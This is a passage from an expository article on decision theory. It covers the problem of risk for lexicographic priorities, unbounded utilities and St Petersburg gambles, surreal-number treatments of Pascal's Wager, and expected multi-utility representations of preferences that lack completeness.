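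In Smith and Jackson's version, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save the victims is to shoot the skiers. One may shoot a skier who is acting deliberately, but never one who is unaware of the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. That shot exceeds the threshold, although two separate shots would each stay below it, and it is hard to see why the number of bullets should matter.

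The paradox also works in reverse. Suppose two artists each need $10,000, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Funding either artist alone is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. Yet the chance that at least one of them produces a masterpiece is above the threshold, so the donor should fund both.

Step 6 is an objection only if it should be permissible to do two acts together when each is permissible. Huemer's principle is that if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb that one can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if one cuts both.

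### Replies to the problem of risk

Someone who favours a threshold can deny that the two convictions are independent, because convicting the second defendant after the first takes the total risk over the limit. Huemer answers that courts try millions of people, so the total would exceed the limit even if each conviction carried only a thousandth of the permitted risk. Counting each jury's risks separately doesn't help much, because a jury that has already convicted somebody might then have to be 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury needs only 95%.

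Aboodi, Borer and Enoch instead apply the threshold to each potential victim. The court may then convict both defendants, because neither has a chance of innocence above 5%. In Huemer's counterexample, the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant or by having a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shooting but allows the destruction of a city, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of dying. This seems a decisive objection to applying the threshold to each victim.

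Thresholds also look arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives one from stochastic dominance, which rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Assume that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. Painting then dominates going to the game exactly when the probability that you promised is at least 50%. Below 50%, going to the game has the better chance of an outcome at least as good as seeing the game without breaking a promise. This threshold follows from a general principle, but it is lenient, since dominance doesn't forbid a 49% risk of breaking a promise.

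Martin Smith follows Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) in keeping the ranked lists but ignoring very small risks. If the agent may ignore any risk below one in 5 million, the drive to buy painkillers is permissible. But the size of a risk depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities, as Barrington objects in *Deontological decision theory* (2022). Suppose the painkiller comes from a pile of 10 million pills, one of them poisoned. The chance of picking any particular pill, poisoned or not, is small enough to ignore, so an agent who lists the pills separately would have to ignore every possible outcome. To avoid this, Smith proposes ignoring risks because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable.

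Ignoring small probabilities also violates independence, because mixing two options with the same third one can reverse their ranking. Suppose the drive has a one-in-4-million chance of killing someone, so the agent prefers to leave the friend with the headache. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the headache clears up by itself, and the agent must choose in advance what to do if it doesn't. The agent now plans to drive, because the overall risk of that plan is one in 8 million, which the agent ignores.

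The ceiling on the value of lesser goods is consistent with all four axioms and blocks step 6. Suppose two acts each carry an 8% risk of killing an innocent person, a risk that counts as a loss of 80, and each act alone would save lives worth 90. Either act is permissible by itself. But once the agent has done one, the other can add at most 10 before the total reaches the ceiling of 100, which is too little to justify the risk. Huemer's principle doesn't apply, because it requires each act to be permissible "whether or not" the agent does the other. The drawback is that the people the second act would save count for very little, merely because the first act saved others.

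Huemer's solution is to accept continuity. If a harm that is sure to occur has a finite weight W, then a probability p of that harm has weight pW. Suppose a death is as bad as W headaches and a drive carries a 1-in-10-million risk of death. One may then drive to relieve a single headache if W is below 10 million, and no probability threshold is needed. But this solution implies that more than W headaches are worse than a death, which believers in strict priority deny.

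### Rare ties and strong preferences

*VNM expected utility theory* accepts that lower levels almost never decide a choice, and concludes that dropping continuity changes little. The first entries in an agent's ranked lists depend on many uncertain details, so two of them will rarely be exactly equal, and an agent who can't tell which is higher should usually keep thinking. The post's most plausible exception is someone bidding in the last seconds of two online auctions for socks, with no time to work out which colour would improve their chances of immortality more. Otherwise, the agent maximises the expected value of the first entry, which is an ordinary real-valued utility function.

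This is the problem of risk again. Ranked lists do add little to their first entry, but dropping continuity still makes a large difference in practice. If the first entry is the chance of avoiding a death, an agent who maximises it never makes a riskier drive to buy painkillers, while an agent who gives headaches some finite weight might. The agent who maximises the first entry also cannot treat every undetectable difference as a tie, because many such differences can add up to a detectable one, and its preferences would then violate transitivity.

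The post also proposes that utility should record only strong preferences, those not infinitely weaker than the strongest ones in a given context. In a context that includes immortality, giving red and green socks the same utility means only that the person wouldn't sacrifice any chance of immortality for either colour. In a context of socks and ice cream, a second utility function records the preference for green. The post applies the same idea to the parent who would rather toss a coin for a car than give it to either child. If death is among the outcomes, equal utilities mean only that she wouldn't increase the risk of death to get the coin toss. If only cars are at stake, equal utilities mean she wouldn't accept a 2% chance of no car to get the toss.

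This reading disregards preferences too weak to satisfy continuity. As a result, an agent may prefer one of two options with equal utility, so the utility function no longer accounts for all of the agent's choices. The reading also requires someone to choose the context. Death is a possible result of almost everything, including a shopping trip, so anyone who uses a smaller context that excludes death is already ignoring small risks.

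### When a large finite weight is enough

If probabilities come in steps, a large finite weight can produce exactly the same choices as a strict priority. The drinker who puts avoiding poison before any improvement in the drink has utilities (−1, 0) for poison, (0, 1) for tea and (0, 0) for milk. If every probability is a multiple of 1/N, each list (a, b) can be replaced with the single number Wa + b, and the drinker's choices stay the same as long as the weight W is large enough.

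If two lotteries have different chances of poison, the chances differ by at least 1/N, which makes a difference of at least W/N to the expected utilities. The second entries range from 0 to 1, so the quality of the drinks makes a difference of at most 1. If W is greater than N, the lottery with the lower chance of poison therefore always has the higher expected utility. If the chances of poison are equal, only the drinks matter. This gives the lexicographic ranking with real-valued utilities. Similarly, a finite record of choices can't prove that a priority is strict, because the record contains some smallest nonzero difference in the chance of poison, and a large enough W fits every choice in it.

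If probabilities are whole percentages, N is 100, so a weight of 101 is enough. A 99% chance of tea with a 1% chance of poison then has expected utility 0.99 − 1.01 = −0.02, just below that of milk.

The imitation fails when finer probabilities become available. If the chance of poison falls to 0.1%, the gamble is worth 0.999 − 0.101 = 0.898, and the drinker takes it, whereas a drinker with a strict priority would still choose milk. A weight of 1,001 restores the priority when probabilities come in tenths of a percent, but not when they come in hundredths. With a weight of W, the drinker accepts the gamble whenever the chance of poison is below 1/(W + 1), the same formula as for death and the penny.

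An agent that puts a finite weight on avoiding poison must accept some small enough risk of it for a better drink. The theorem covers all mixtures of lotteries, so the risk can be arbitrarily small. A 1% chance of a lottery with a 1% chance of poison gives a one-in-10,000 chance of poison, and ten 1% stages give one in 10²⁰.

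## Infinite values and lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

The basic theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and it sets no limit on how large utilities can be. If an agent values every extra dollar equally, their utility has no upper bound, but the expected utility of each lottery is still finite because it is a sum of finitely many terms. Problems arise when the agent also has preferences over lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

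Even if an agent satisfies the four axioms, its ranking of finite lotteries doesn't determine its ranking of lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, as the forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains. We need a further principle to connect an infinite lottery with its outcomes, and the usual choice is dominance. Suppose we can pair up the outcomes of two lotteries so that the outcomes in each pair have the same probability and the first lottery's outcome is always at least as good as the second's. Dominance then requires the first lottery to be at least as good as the second.

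### The St Petersburg gamble

In the coin-tossing game that Bernoulli discussed, now known as the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads. The gamble pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected payout in dollars is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which exceeds every finite sum. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the expected utility is finite, and the gamble is worth exactly $4 to a person who has no other money.

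The logarithm helps only with these prizes. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) credits Karl Menger with observing in 1934 that one can build a gamble with infinite expected utility for any unbounded utility function. If utility is the natural logarithm of the money, prizes of about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and a gamble that continues this sequence has infinite expected utility.

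People's reluctance to pay much for the original gamble is a separate matter, as Shapley (1976) argued in *Lotteries and Menus*. If the game stops after 40 tosses, the largest prize is about $1.1 trillion and the expected payout is $40. Even $40 looks like too much to pay, although nothing in the shortened game is infinite.

### Why continuity requires bounded utilities

If an agent's preferences over all infinite lotteries satisfy both dominance and the four axioms, the agent's utilities must have an upper limit. To see why, suppose there is no upper limit.

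1. Choose an outcome z and give it utility 0. There are outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on.
2. Let S be the lottery that gives x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼, and in general xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ.
3. Let Sₙ be a shortened version, which gives the first n prizes with the same probabilities and z otherwise. Each prize adds at least 1 to its expected utility, so U(Sₙ) is at least n.
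4. Take any ordinary prize y that is better than z, and any probability α above 0. A chance α of Sₙ, with z otherwise, has expected utility of at least αn. This is more than u(y) if n is greater than u(y)/α.
5. By dominance, a chance α of S is at least as good as the same chance of Sₙ. Any chance of S, however small, is therefore better than y.
6. But S ≻ y ≻ z, so continuity requires some small enough chance of S to be worse than y, which contradicts step 5.

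For example, if y has utility 1,000 and α is one in a million, a shortened gamble with just over a billion prizes is enough. The same argument with prizes of utility −2, −4, −8 and so on shows that utilities also have a lower limit. Beckstead and Thomas trace the conflict with continuity to a 1965 work by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

S acts like an infinitely good prize even though each of its outcomes is only finitely good. If utilities are bounded, no such lottery exists, because every lottery with infinitely many outcomes has a finite expected utility.

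### A ticket without a price

Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that the St Petersburg gamble isn't worth an infinite amount. They imagine Lin, who values money linearly. By dominance, a ticket for the gamble is worth more to Lin than any finite sum. But if Lin has something worth more than every finite sum, such as true love, Lin shouldn't give it up for the ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum. Every possible prize is therefore worth either less or more than the ticket. Inventing new prizes to fill the gap doesn't help, because each of them would also be worth less or more than the ticket.

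Lin's preferences also lead to a loss. Lin holds ticket A, and a stranger offers to exchange it for $100 plus ticket B, which is for a separate St Petersburg game. The return taxi ride costs $50, so Lin sets off. On the doorstep, Lin learns that B has paid $16. Lin values the unplayed ticket A at more than $116, so Lin refuses the exchange and goes home with the same ticket and $50 less. Lin would have refused whatever B had paid, so staying at home would have been better.

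Savage's sure-thing principle rules out the finite version of this mistake. Savage described a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it even if he doesn't know who will win. Russell and Isaacs extend the principle to questions with infinitely many possible answers, such as how much ticket B has paid. For lotteries, the extended principle is *countable independence*. If p₁ ≿ q₁, p₂ ≿ q₂ and so on, then a mixture of all the p's is at least as good as a mixture of all the q's in the same proportions. If pᵢ ≻ qᵢ for some i with positive probability, the mixture of the p's is strictly better.

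No agent with St Petersburg preferences can satisfy countable independence. The lottery S is better than each of its prizes. S is a mixture of those prizes, but it is also a mixture of copies of itself in the same proportions. Since each copy of S is better than the prize it replaces, countable independence would make S better than itself, which is a contradiction.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting independence apply just as well to infinite mixtures. An agent who violates independence for either finite or infinite mixtures can end up with a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another available plan, or can pay to avoid information. If these results count against an agent in finite cases, they seem to count in infinite cases too.

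Unbounded utilities also threaten the assumption that only the final probabilities matter. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show that an agent who adds up the values of gambles can't be indifferent between all St Petersburg tickets. Let Z be the payout of one game, and toss a separate coin. Ticket X pays $2 on heads and twice Z on tails. Ticket Y pays $2 on tails and twice Z on heads. Both tickets have a ½ chance of paying $2, a ¼ chance of paying $4 and so on, just like Z. But X and Y together always pay $2 more than twice Z. If the values of gambles add up, at least one of X and Y must be better than Z, although all three are the same lottery.

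### Infinite values without St Petersburg gambles

Russell and Isaacs keep countable independence and give up continuity, which they regard as a technical convenience. The drinker who puts avoiding poison before any improvement in the drink violates continuity. This drinker still satisfies countable independence, because both entries in the drinker's lists of utilities are bounded.

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves in general that complete and transitive preferences satisfy countable independence exactly when they can be represented by lists of numbers between −1 and 1, compared lexicographically. A lottery's value is again found by taking the expected value of each entry. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, a single bounded number can replace the list.

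The lists can be infinitely long, but any two different lists must have a most important entry at which they differ. A person may put today's happiness before any amount of tomorrow's, tomorrow's before any amount of the next day's, and so on without end. They can't rank the days in the opposite order, because two lists could then differ on every day and have no most important difference. Hausner's axioms do allow an endless sequence of prizes, each infinitely better than the one before. But a lottery that gives every prize some positive probability would be better than each of its own prizes, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

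A condition that Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness covers both cases. It rules out any infinite sequence of lotteries in which the first is better than some baseline and each later one is at least twice as good as the one before. One lottery is at least twice as good as another if an even chance of it, with the baseline otherwise, is at least as good as the other for certain. Limitedness and ordinary independence are together equivalent to countable independence.

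Russell and Isaacs are not sure whether to accept this result. They give the example of Methuselah, who would pay a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. These preferences seem perfectly sensible, but they violate Limitedness if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar. The philosopher Vann McGee objects that a bounded utility function would require someone to give up a thousand years of utter happiness, starting at some distant date, for a Snickers bar today. His objection assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same utility however long the person lives.

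### Impossibility results without a utility function

The conflict doesn't depend on assigning numbers to outcomes. Christiano (2022), in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction from three principles:

- Antisymmetry: A and B are never each strictly better than the other.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last.
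- Dominance for mixtures: if each of infinitely many lotteries is strictly better than its counterpart, a mixture of the better lotteries is strictly better than the same mixture of their counterparts.

The proof splits a St Petersburg lottery into parts and improves every part, yet the result is the original lottery. The proof doesn't use completeness or transitivity.

A second result covers agents for whom outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. It needs only a weaker form of dominance: if infinitely many lotteries are all better than a given outcome, any mixture of them is also better than that outcome, and the same holds for worse. Suppose a lottery gives outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. We can group the outcomes in two ways.

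| Grouping | Expected utility of each group |
|---|---|
| (1, −3), (9, −27), … | −⅓, −3, … |
| 1 alone, (−3, 9), (−27, 81), … | 1, 1, 9, … |

Within each pair, the first outcome is twice as likely as the second, so the first pair is worth ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 3 = −⅓. Every group in the first row is worse than an outcome worth 0, so the whole lottery must be worse too. But every group in the second row is better than an outcome worth 0, so the lottery must also be better than that outcome.

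If the outcomes are worth 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, each pair is worth exactly 0. If a mixture of equally good lotteries is as good as each of them, the first grouping makes the whole lottery exactly as good as an outcome worth 0. The second grouping makes it an even mixture of an outcome worth 1 and something as good as 0, and that mixture should be better than 0. A person who wants to keep unbounded utilities must therefore reject the principle about mixtures of equally good lotteries, which is even more modest than dominance, or give up either transitivity or the idea that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery lies between them in value.

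Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities. For people who can't do that, Christiano first recommended giving up preferences over lotteries and representing uncertainty in some other way, but later became more willing to give up dominance.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous prizes

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conflict by starting with finite lotteries. You are due to die tonight, but you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives you 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you will almost certainly die tonight, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

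Any theory for ranking gambles must be *reckless*, be *timid* or violate transitivity. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up any certain prize for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite one. Under a timid theory, a tiny reduction in the probability of a prize is sometimes not worth accepting, no matter how much larger the prize becomes. If a theory violates transitivity, each trade in a sequence can be an improvement even though the final gamble isn't better than the first. An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless if the utility of the prizes has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

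Recklessness implies that some gamble is better than each of its outcomes, even if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. For any prize x₀, there is a prize x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀, a prize x₂ such that a ¼ chance of x₂ is better than x₁, and so on. By dominance and transitivity, a gamble that gives each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is better than every prize it can deliver. The agent must therefore reject dominance or the principle that one lottery is better than another if it is better than every prize the other can deliver.

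Timidity has unwelcome consequences even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose a coin toss gives happiness on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and 10¹⁰ years of happy life already come very close to the upper limit of utility. An agent might then refuse to increase the happy years from 10¹⁰ to 10⁸⁰ if this added one second to the misery.

Lives in distant galaxies can also affect a timid agent's choices. Suppose the agent can either create some lives with a tiny probability, or create a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The second option seems obviously better. But if the extra lives would exist only when a distant galaxy is full of good lives, total value may be so close to its limit that the agent doesn't prefer the second option. The agent can't influence the distant galaxy, so it is hard to see why that galaxy should matter this much.

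Beckstead and Thomas don't choose among the three. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it is reasonable to become more confident in that option in response to their arguments. They also show that timidity may be hard to maintain for someone who is unsure which theory of value is correct. If the agent and all the theories satisfy the axioms, and the agent prefers whatever every theory ranks higher, the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If even one theory's function is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too, however little the agent believes in that theory.

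### Limiting the lotteries

The contradictions all depend on infinite lotteries, so we could keep unbounded utilities and exclude the lotteries that produce them. Savage's own axioms imply bounded utilities, but Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, replaces that restriction with a condition called truncation-continuity. The condition allows distributions with a finite average, including normal distributions, which have no largest possible value. An agent whose preferences cover only lotteries with finite expected utilities can satisfy all four axioms. Countable independence also holds if the mixtures have finite expected utilities too.

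Several people who replied to Christiano's post favour this solution and would allow outcomes to be arbitrarily good or bad if the extreme ones are unlikely enough.

If an agent gives any positive probability to being offered a St Petersburg gamble, each of its options may already contain a small chance of one. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* argues that this happens with the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical rule that gives hypotheses higher probabilities if shorter computer programs can generate them. A short program can describe a universe with enormous utility, so the utilities grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and the expected utility is infinite.

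Allowing only finite lotteries would avoid this, but Christiano doubts that the restriction makes sense for someone who thinks there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a child could grow up to face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. The parents' choices about how to raise the child then seem to have infinitely many possible outcomes.

### Surreal numbers

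Infinite prizes raise a different problem, even in a lottery with two outcomes. If eternal life has a utility of ∞, a 1% chance of it is worth as much as a certainty of it. Dominance fails too, because eternal life with an extra cup of tea is worth ∞ + 1, which is no larger than ∞.

The mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers make these distinctions. We build them in stages, and each new number is the simplest one between a set of earlier numbers on its left and a set on its right. With nothing on either side, we get 0. With 0 on the left and nothing on the right, we get 1, written {0 | }. Then {1 | } is 2, and {0 | 1} is ½. After all the finite stages, we can put every whole number on the left, which gives an infinite number,

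ω = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | }.

Putting 0 on the left and 1, ½, ¼, … on the right gives the infinitesimal 1/ω. Later stages produce ω − 1, ω/2, ω² and many other numbers. The usual rules of arithmetic still hold, so ω + 1 is greater than ω, and half of ω is less than ω.

Chen and Rubio, in *Surreal Decisions* (2021), use surreal numbers as both utilities and probabilities. If eternal life is worth the infinite number ω and a cup of tea is worth 1, then a 1% chance of eternal life, with tea otherwise, is worth 0.01ω + 0.99. This is more than any finite number of cups of tea is worth, but less than a 2% chance of eternal life.

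Their representation theorem keeps completeness and transitivity, and extends independence to mixtures with surreal probabilities. It replaces ordinary continuity with Continuity\*, the exact-indifference form of continuity with any surreal number from 0 to 1 allowed as the probability. An agent who prefers every positive real probability of eternal life to tea can satisfy Continuity\* by being indifferent between the tea and a 1/ω chance of eternal life.

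The theorem adds new lotteries until a form of continuity holds again, as hyperreal probabilities did for the socks, so it doesn't show what happens when we simply drop continuity. With these lotteries added, the agent must have preferences over infinitesimal chances.

### Pascal's Wager

In the best-known problem with an infinite prize, the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that one should live a religious life even if God probably doesn't exist, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite cost. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless agents must reason similarly. Whatever finite prize such an agent could have for sure, it prefers a tiny chance of some large enough finite prize. The same chance of an infinite prize is at least as good, so the agent must also prefer that to the sure prize. A civilisation of such agents might spend nearly all its resources looking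 for an infinite prize that doesn't exist, instead of building a utopia.

A common objection to Pascal's wager is that mixed strategies are as good as the pure strategy of becoming religious. If heaven has utility ∞, then becoming religious only if a coin lands heads, or only after winning the lottery, also has infinite expected utility. Almost any way of life carries some chance of ending in religion, so the argument would give no reason to prefer one to another.

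This objection fails if utilities can be surreal numbers. Suppose God exists with probability 1%, heaven has utility ω, and a religious life has utility −1 if God doesn't exist. Not wagering has utility 0 either way.

| Strategy | Expected utility if heaven is worth ∞ | Expected utility if heaven is worth ω |
|---|---|---|
| Wager | ∞ | 0.01ω − 0.99 |
| Toss a coin and wager on heads | ∞ | 0.005ω − 0.495 |
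| Don't wager | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the pure strategy is infinitely better than the coin toss. Chen and Rubio show that it beats every mixed strategy.

The other familiar objection is that there are many possible gods. If two gods each offer ω to their own followers and nothing to anyone else, it is better to bet on the god more likely to exist. If the less likely god offers ω² instead, the order reverses. Someone who gives a god probability 1/ω values a reward of ω from that god at 1, so a finite loss of 2 outweighs it. Chen and Rubio conclude that the Wager is mathematically coherent, but that whether someone should accept it depends on how likely they think each god is. It therefore can't do what Pascal hoped, which was to persuade everyone regardless of their beliefs.

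Surreal utilities solve this problem only because the Wager has finitely many possible outcomes. They don't give the St Petersburg gamble a value. That value would have to be greater than every whole number, but a certain prize greater than every whole number is better than anything the gamble can pay. We can't define the value as a limit either, because there is no smallest surreal number above 1, 2, 3 and so on. If v is above them all, so is v − 1. Chen and Rubio restrict their theory to finitely many states of the world, so infinite sums don't arise. For infinite lotteries, Russell and Isaacs's argument rules out any system of values that respects dominance and gives Lin's ticket a price, however many infinite numbers the system contains.

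## Without completeness: a set of utility functions

An agent who violates continuity can still rank every pair of lotteries. But von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in their book that it may be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither choose between two options nor call them equally desirable. They thought a mathematical theory of such preferences was possible and would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They didn't develop it because they considered it more complicated and less satisfactory than their own theory.

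Aumann (1962) gave the first systematic theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought none of the axioms described people accurately, but that only completeness was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He couldn't see how to work out von Neumann and Morgenstern's suggestion, so he proved a weaker result. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that a set of ordinary utility functions can describe an agent without complete preferences.

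### Incomparable or equally good

Incomparability is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference. A small improvement tells them apart. Suppose A and B are equally good, and A⁺ is slightly better than A. Then A⁺ must be better than B. By transitivity, A⁺ ≿ A and A ≿ B imply A⁺ ≿ B. If B ≿ A⁺ were also true, then A would be at least as good as A⁺, which it isn't. But if A and B are incomparable, A⁺ and B may be incomparable too. This is the situation of the drinker who still can't rank tea against coffee after the host adds a biscuit to the tea. (Some proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown rely on the same insensitivity, between running for a shorter and a longer time.)

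The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of this test in Savage's 1954 work and a full version in a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. The best-known example is Joseph Raz's choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. Even a slightly better legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the original two careers can't be equally good.

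Some philosophers reply that one career is better and we just don't know which. John Broome argues that such cases are vague, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Ruth Chang thinks the careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

These replies are about how good the careers are, but the completeness axiom is about what the agent prefers. Someone who doesn't know which career is better may have no preference between them without being indifferent. Parity also violates the axiom, because neither of two options on a par is at least as good as the other. The reply from vagueness is harder to dismiss, but it fits well with a set of utility functions, since each way of making the comparison precise can have its own function.

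### Two utility functions and four lotteries

A multi-utility representation is a set U of utility functions such that

p ≿ q exactly when every u in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q.

The functions could belong to different people, like the two guests whose host prefers a lottery only if it is at least as good for both. They could also belong to one person, such as someone unsure about their future tastes or a car buyer who cares about price, safety and style (Leonetti, 2022, *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*).

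Suppose the drinker has two utility functions. The first, u₁, is 1 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0 for milk. The second, u₂, is 0.5 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for milk.

| Lottery | Expected u₁ | Expected u₂ | Better than | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tea for certain | 1 | 0.5 | D | B, C |
| B: coffee for certain | 0.5 | 1 | D | A, C |
| C: 40% tea, 40% coffee, 20% milk | 0.6 | 0.6 | D | A, B |
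| D: 50% tea, 50% milk | 0.5 | 0.25 | None | None |

The drinker can rank three of the six pairs. B is better than D because u₁ gives them the same value and u₂ gives B a higher one. Neither function has priority, unlike in a lexicographic list, so a higher u₁ can't make up for a lower u₂.

If a biscuit adds 0.1 to the tea's value under both functions, tea with a biscuit has the values 1.1 and 0.6 and is still incomparable with coffee. The drinker is therefore insensitive to small improvements in the tea, which would become better than coffee only if its second value rose by at least 0.5.

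### From favourable changes to utility functions

The utility functions come from the geometry of changes, which are differences between lotteries. A change is favourable if it is at least as good as no change. Independence and transitivity are enough to show that sums and positive multiples of favourable changes are also favourable, so the favourable changes form a convex cone even without completeness.

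For a drinker with complete and continuous preferences, the cone fills half of the space, on one side of a flat boundary, and a single utility function measures the distance from that boundary. Without completeness, some changes are neither favourable nor the reverse of a favourable change, so the cone is narrower. In the example, it is a wedge with one edge in the direction (2, −1, −1), where the entries are the changes in the probabilities of tea, coffee and milk. Moving this way raises the expected value of u₁ and leaves that of u₂ unchanged. Moving along the other edge, (−1, 2, −1), raises the expected value of u₂ and leaves that of u₁ unchanged.

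The utility functions can be recovered from the cone if it is closed, meaning that it contains its own edges. For any change v outside the cone, the separating hyperplane theorem then gives a flat boundary through zero, with the whole cone on one side and v strictly on the other. Distance from this boundary, counted as negative on v's side, is a linear function of changes, so it gives a utility function that is at least 0 for every favourable change and negative for v.

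Let U contain every utility function that is at least 0 on the whole cone. This set represents ≿. If p ≿ q, then p − q is in the cone, so every function in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q. If p ≿ q is false, then p − q is outside the cone, and at least one function in U gives p a lower expected value than q.

Continuity makes the cone closed. If the host ranks one lottery above another only when both guests strictly gain, the cone is a wedge without its edges, so it is not closed. No set of utility functions can represent these preferences, because any linear function that is at least 0 inside the wedge is also at least 0 on its edges.

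With three outcomes, two functions are enough for a wedge like this one, one for each edge. Describing a drinker who can't compare any two different lotteries takes three, because that drinker's cone contains only the zero change, and two half-planes with zero on their boundaries always share other changes too. With four outcomes, the cone can be round, like an ice cream cone, and describing it then takes infinitely many functions.

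### The full theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem also covers infinitely many outcomes, as long as they form a compact metric space, such as the sums of money from $0 to $100. In such a space, any two outcomes have a distance between them, and every infinite sequence of outcomes has a subsequence that converges to an outcome in the space. The lotteries include all probability distributions over the outcomes, such as an even spread from $0 to $100. A sequence of lotteries converges to p if the expected value of every continuous function of the outcomes converges to its expected value under p.

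Their continuity axiom requires that if pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p ≿ q. The theorem is that a transitive preference relation, under which every lottery is at least as good as itself, satisfies independence and this continuity axiom if and only if it has a multi-utility representation. The set U can be chosen to be closed and convex, and all its functions are continuous.

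Their independence axiom only requires that mixing two lotteries with a third preserve a preference between them, not that removing the shared part preserve it too. Their stronger continuity axiom supplies this other half of independence. For example, the tea purist, who ranks certain tea first and all other lotteries equal, satisfies the first half but fails the continuity axiom. To the purist, certain milk is at least as good as a 99% chance of tea, a 99.9% chance and so on, but not as good as certain tea.

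A manuscript version of the paper, under the pseudonym Manolo (2002), gives the proof. The hard part is showing that the cone is closed when there are infinitely many outcomes. A sequence of favourable changes λₙ(pₙ − qₙ) might converge while pₙ and qₙ get closer together and λₙ grows without limit. The proof cancels the probability that each pair of lotteries shares, which keeps the multiples bounded. Compactness then guarantees that some subsequence of the remaining lotteries converges, and continuity ensures that the limits are ranked the same way as those lotteries.

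For example, suppose all we know about an agent is that it prefers more money to less. Let U contain every continuous utility function that never falls as money increases. Then p ≿ q exactly when p is at least as likely as q to pay more than any given amount, which is called first-order stochastic dominance. The agent prefers an even chance of $10 or $30 to an even chance of $0 or $20, but can't compare the first gamble with a certain $20.

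### How unique the set is

Many different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. In the example, we could replace u₁ with 10u₁ + 3 without changing any comparison. We could also add any function, such as u₁ + u₂, that gives one lottery at least as high a value as another whenever u₁ and u₂ both do.

Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when enlarging each one gives the same set. Enlarging a set means adding all constant functions, then all sums of non-negative multiples of the functions it now contains, then all limits of those sums. The result is the largest set that represents the same preferences. In the example, it consists of every function au₁ + bu₂ + c with a and b at least 0. If the original set has only one function u, the enlarged set consists of every au + c with a at least 0. Those with a greater than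 0 are the usual positive affine transformations of u.

The theorem therefore fixes the unanimous verdicts but not the relative importance of the functions. We can multiply u₁ by 10 and leave u₂ alone without changing any unanimous verdict, so the drinker's preferences don't determine how much a unit of u₁ counts against a unit of u₂.

### Aumann's one-way utility

Aumann's earlier result gives the agent a single utility function. For finitely many outcomes, and with a weaker continuity axiom, Aumann proved that there is a linear function w such that

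p ≻ q implies w(p) > w(q), and p ∼ q implies w(p) = w(q).

The implications go only one way, since w can give p a higher value when the agent has no preference. In the example, w could be u₁ + u₂, which gives 1.5 to A and B, 1.2 to C and 0.75 to D. It correctly puts D last, but it also puts C below A and B, which are incomparable with C. If w were 10u₁ + u₂, it would put A above B. We can't tell from either function which of its comparisons are real preferences. u₁ alone doesn't qualify as w, because it gives B and D the same value although B is better.

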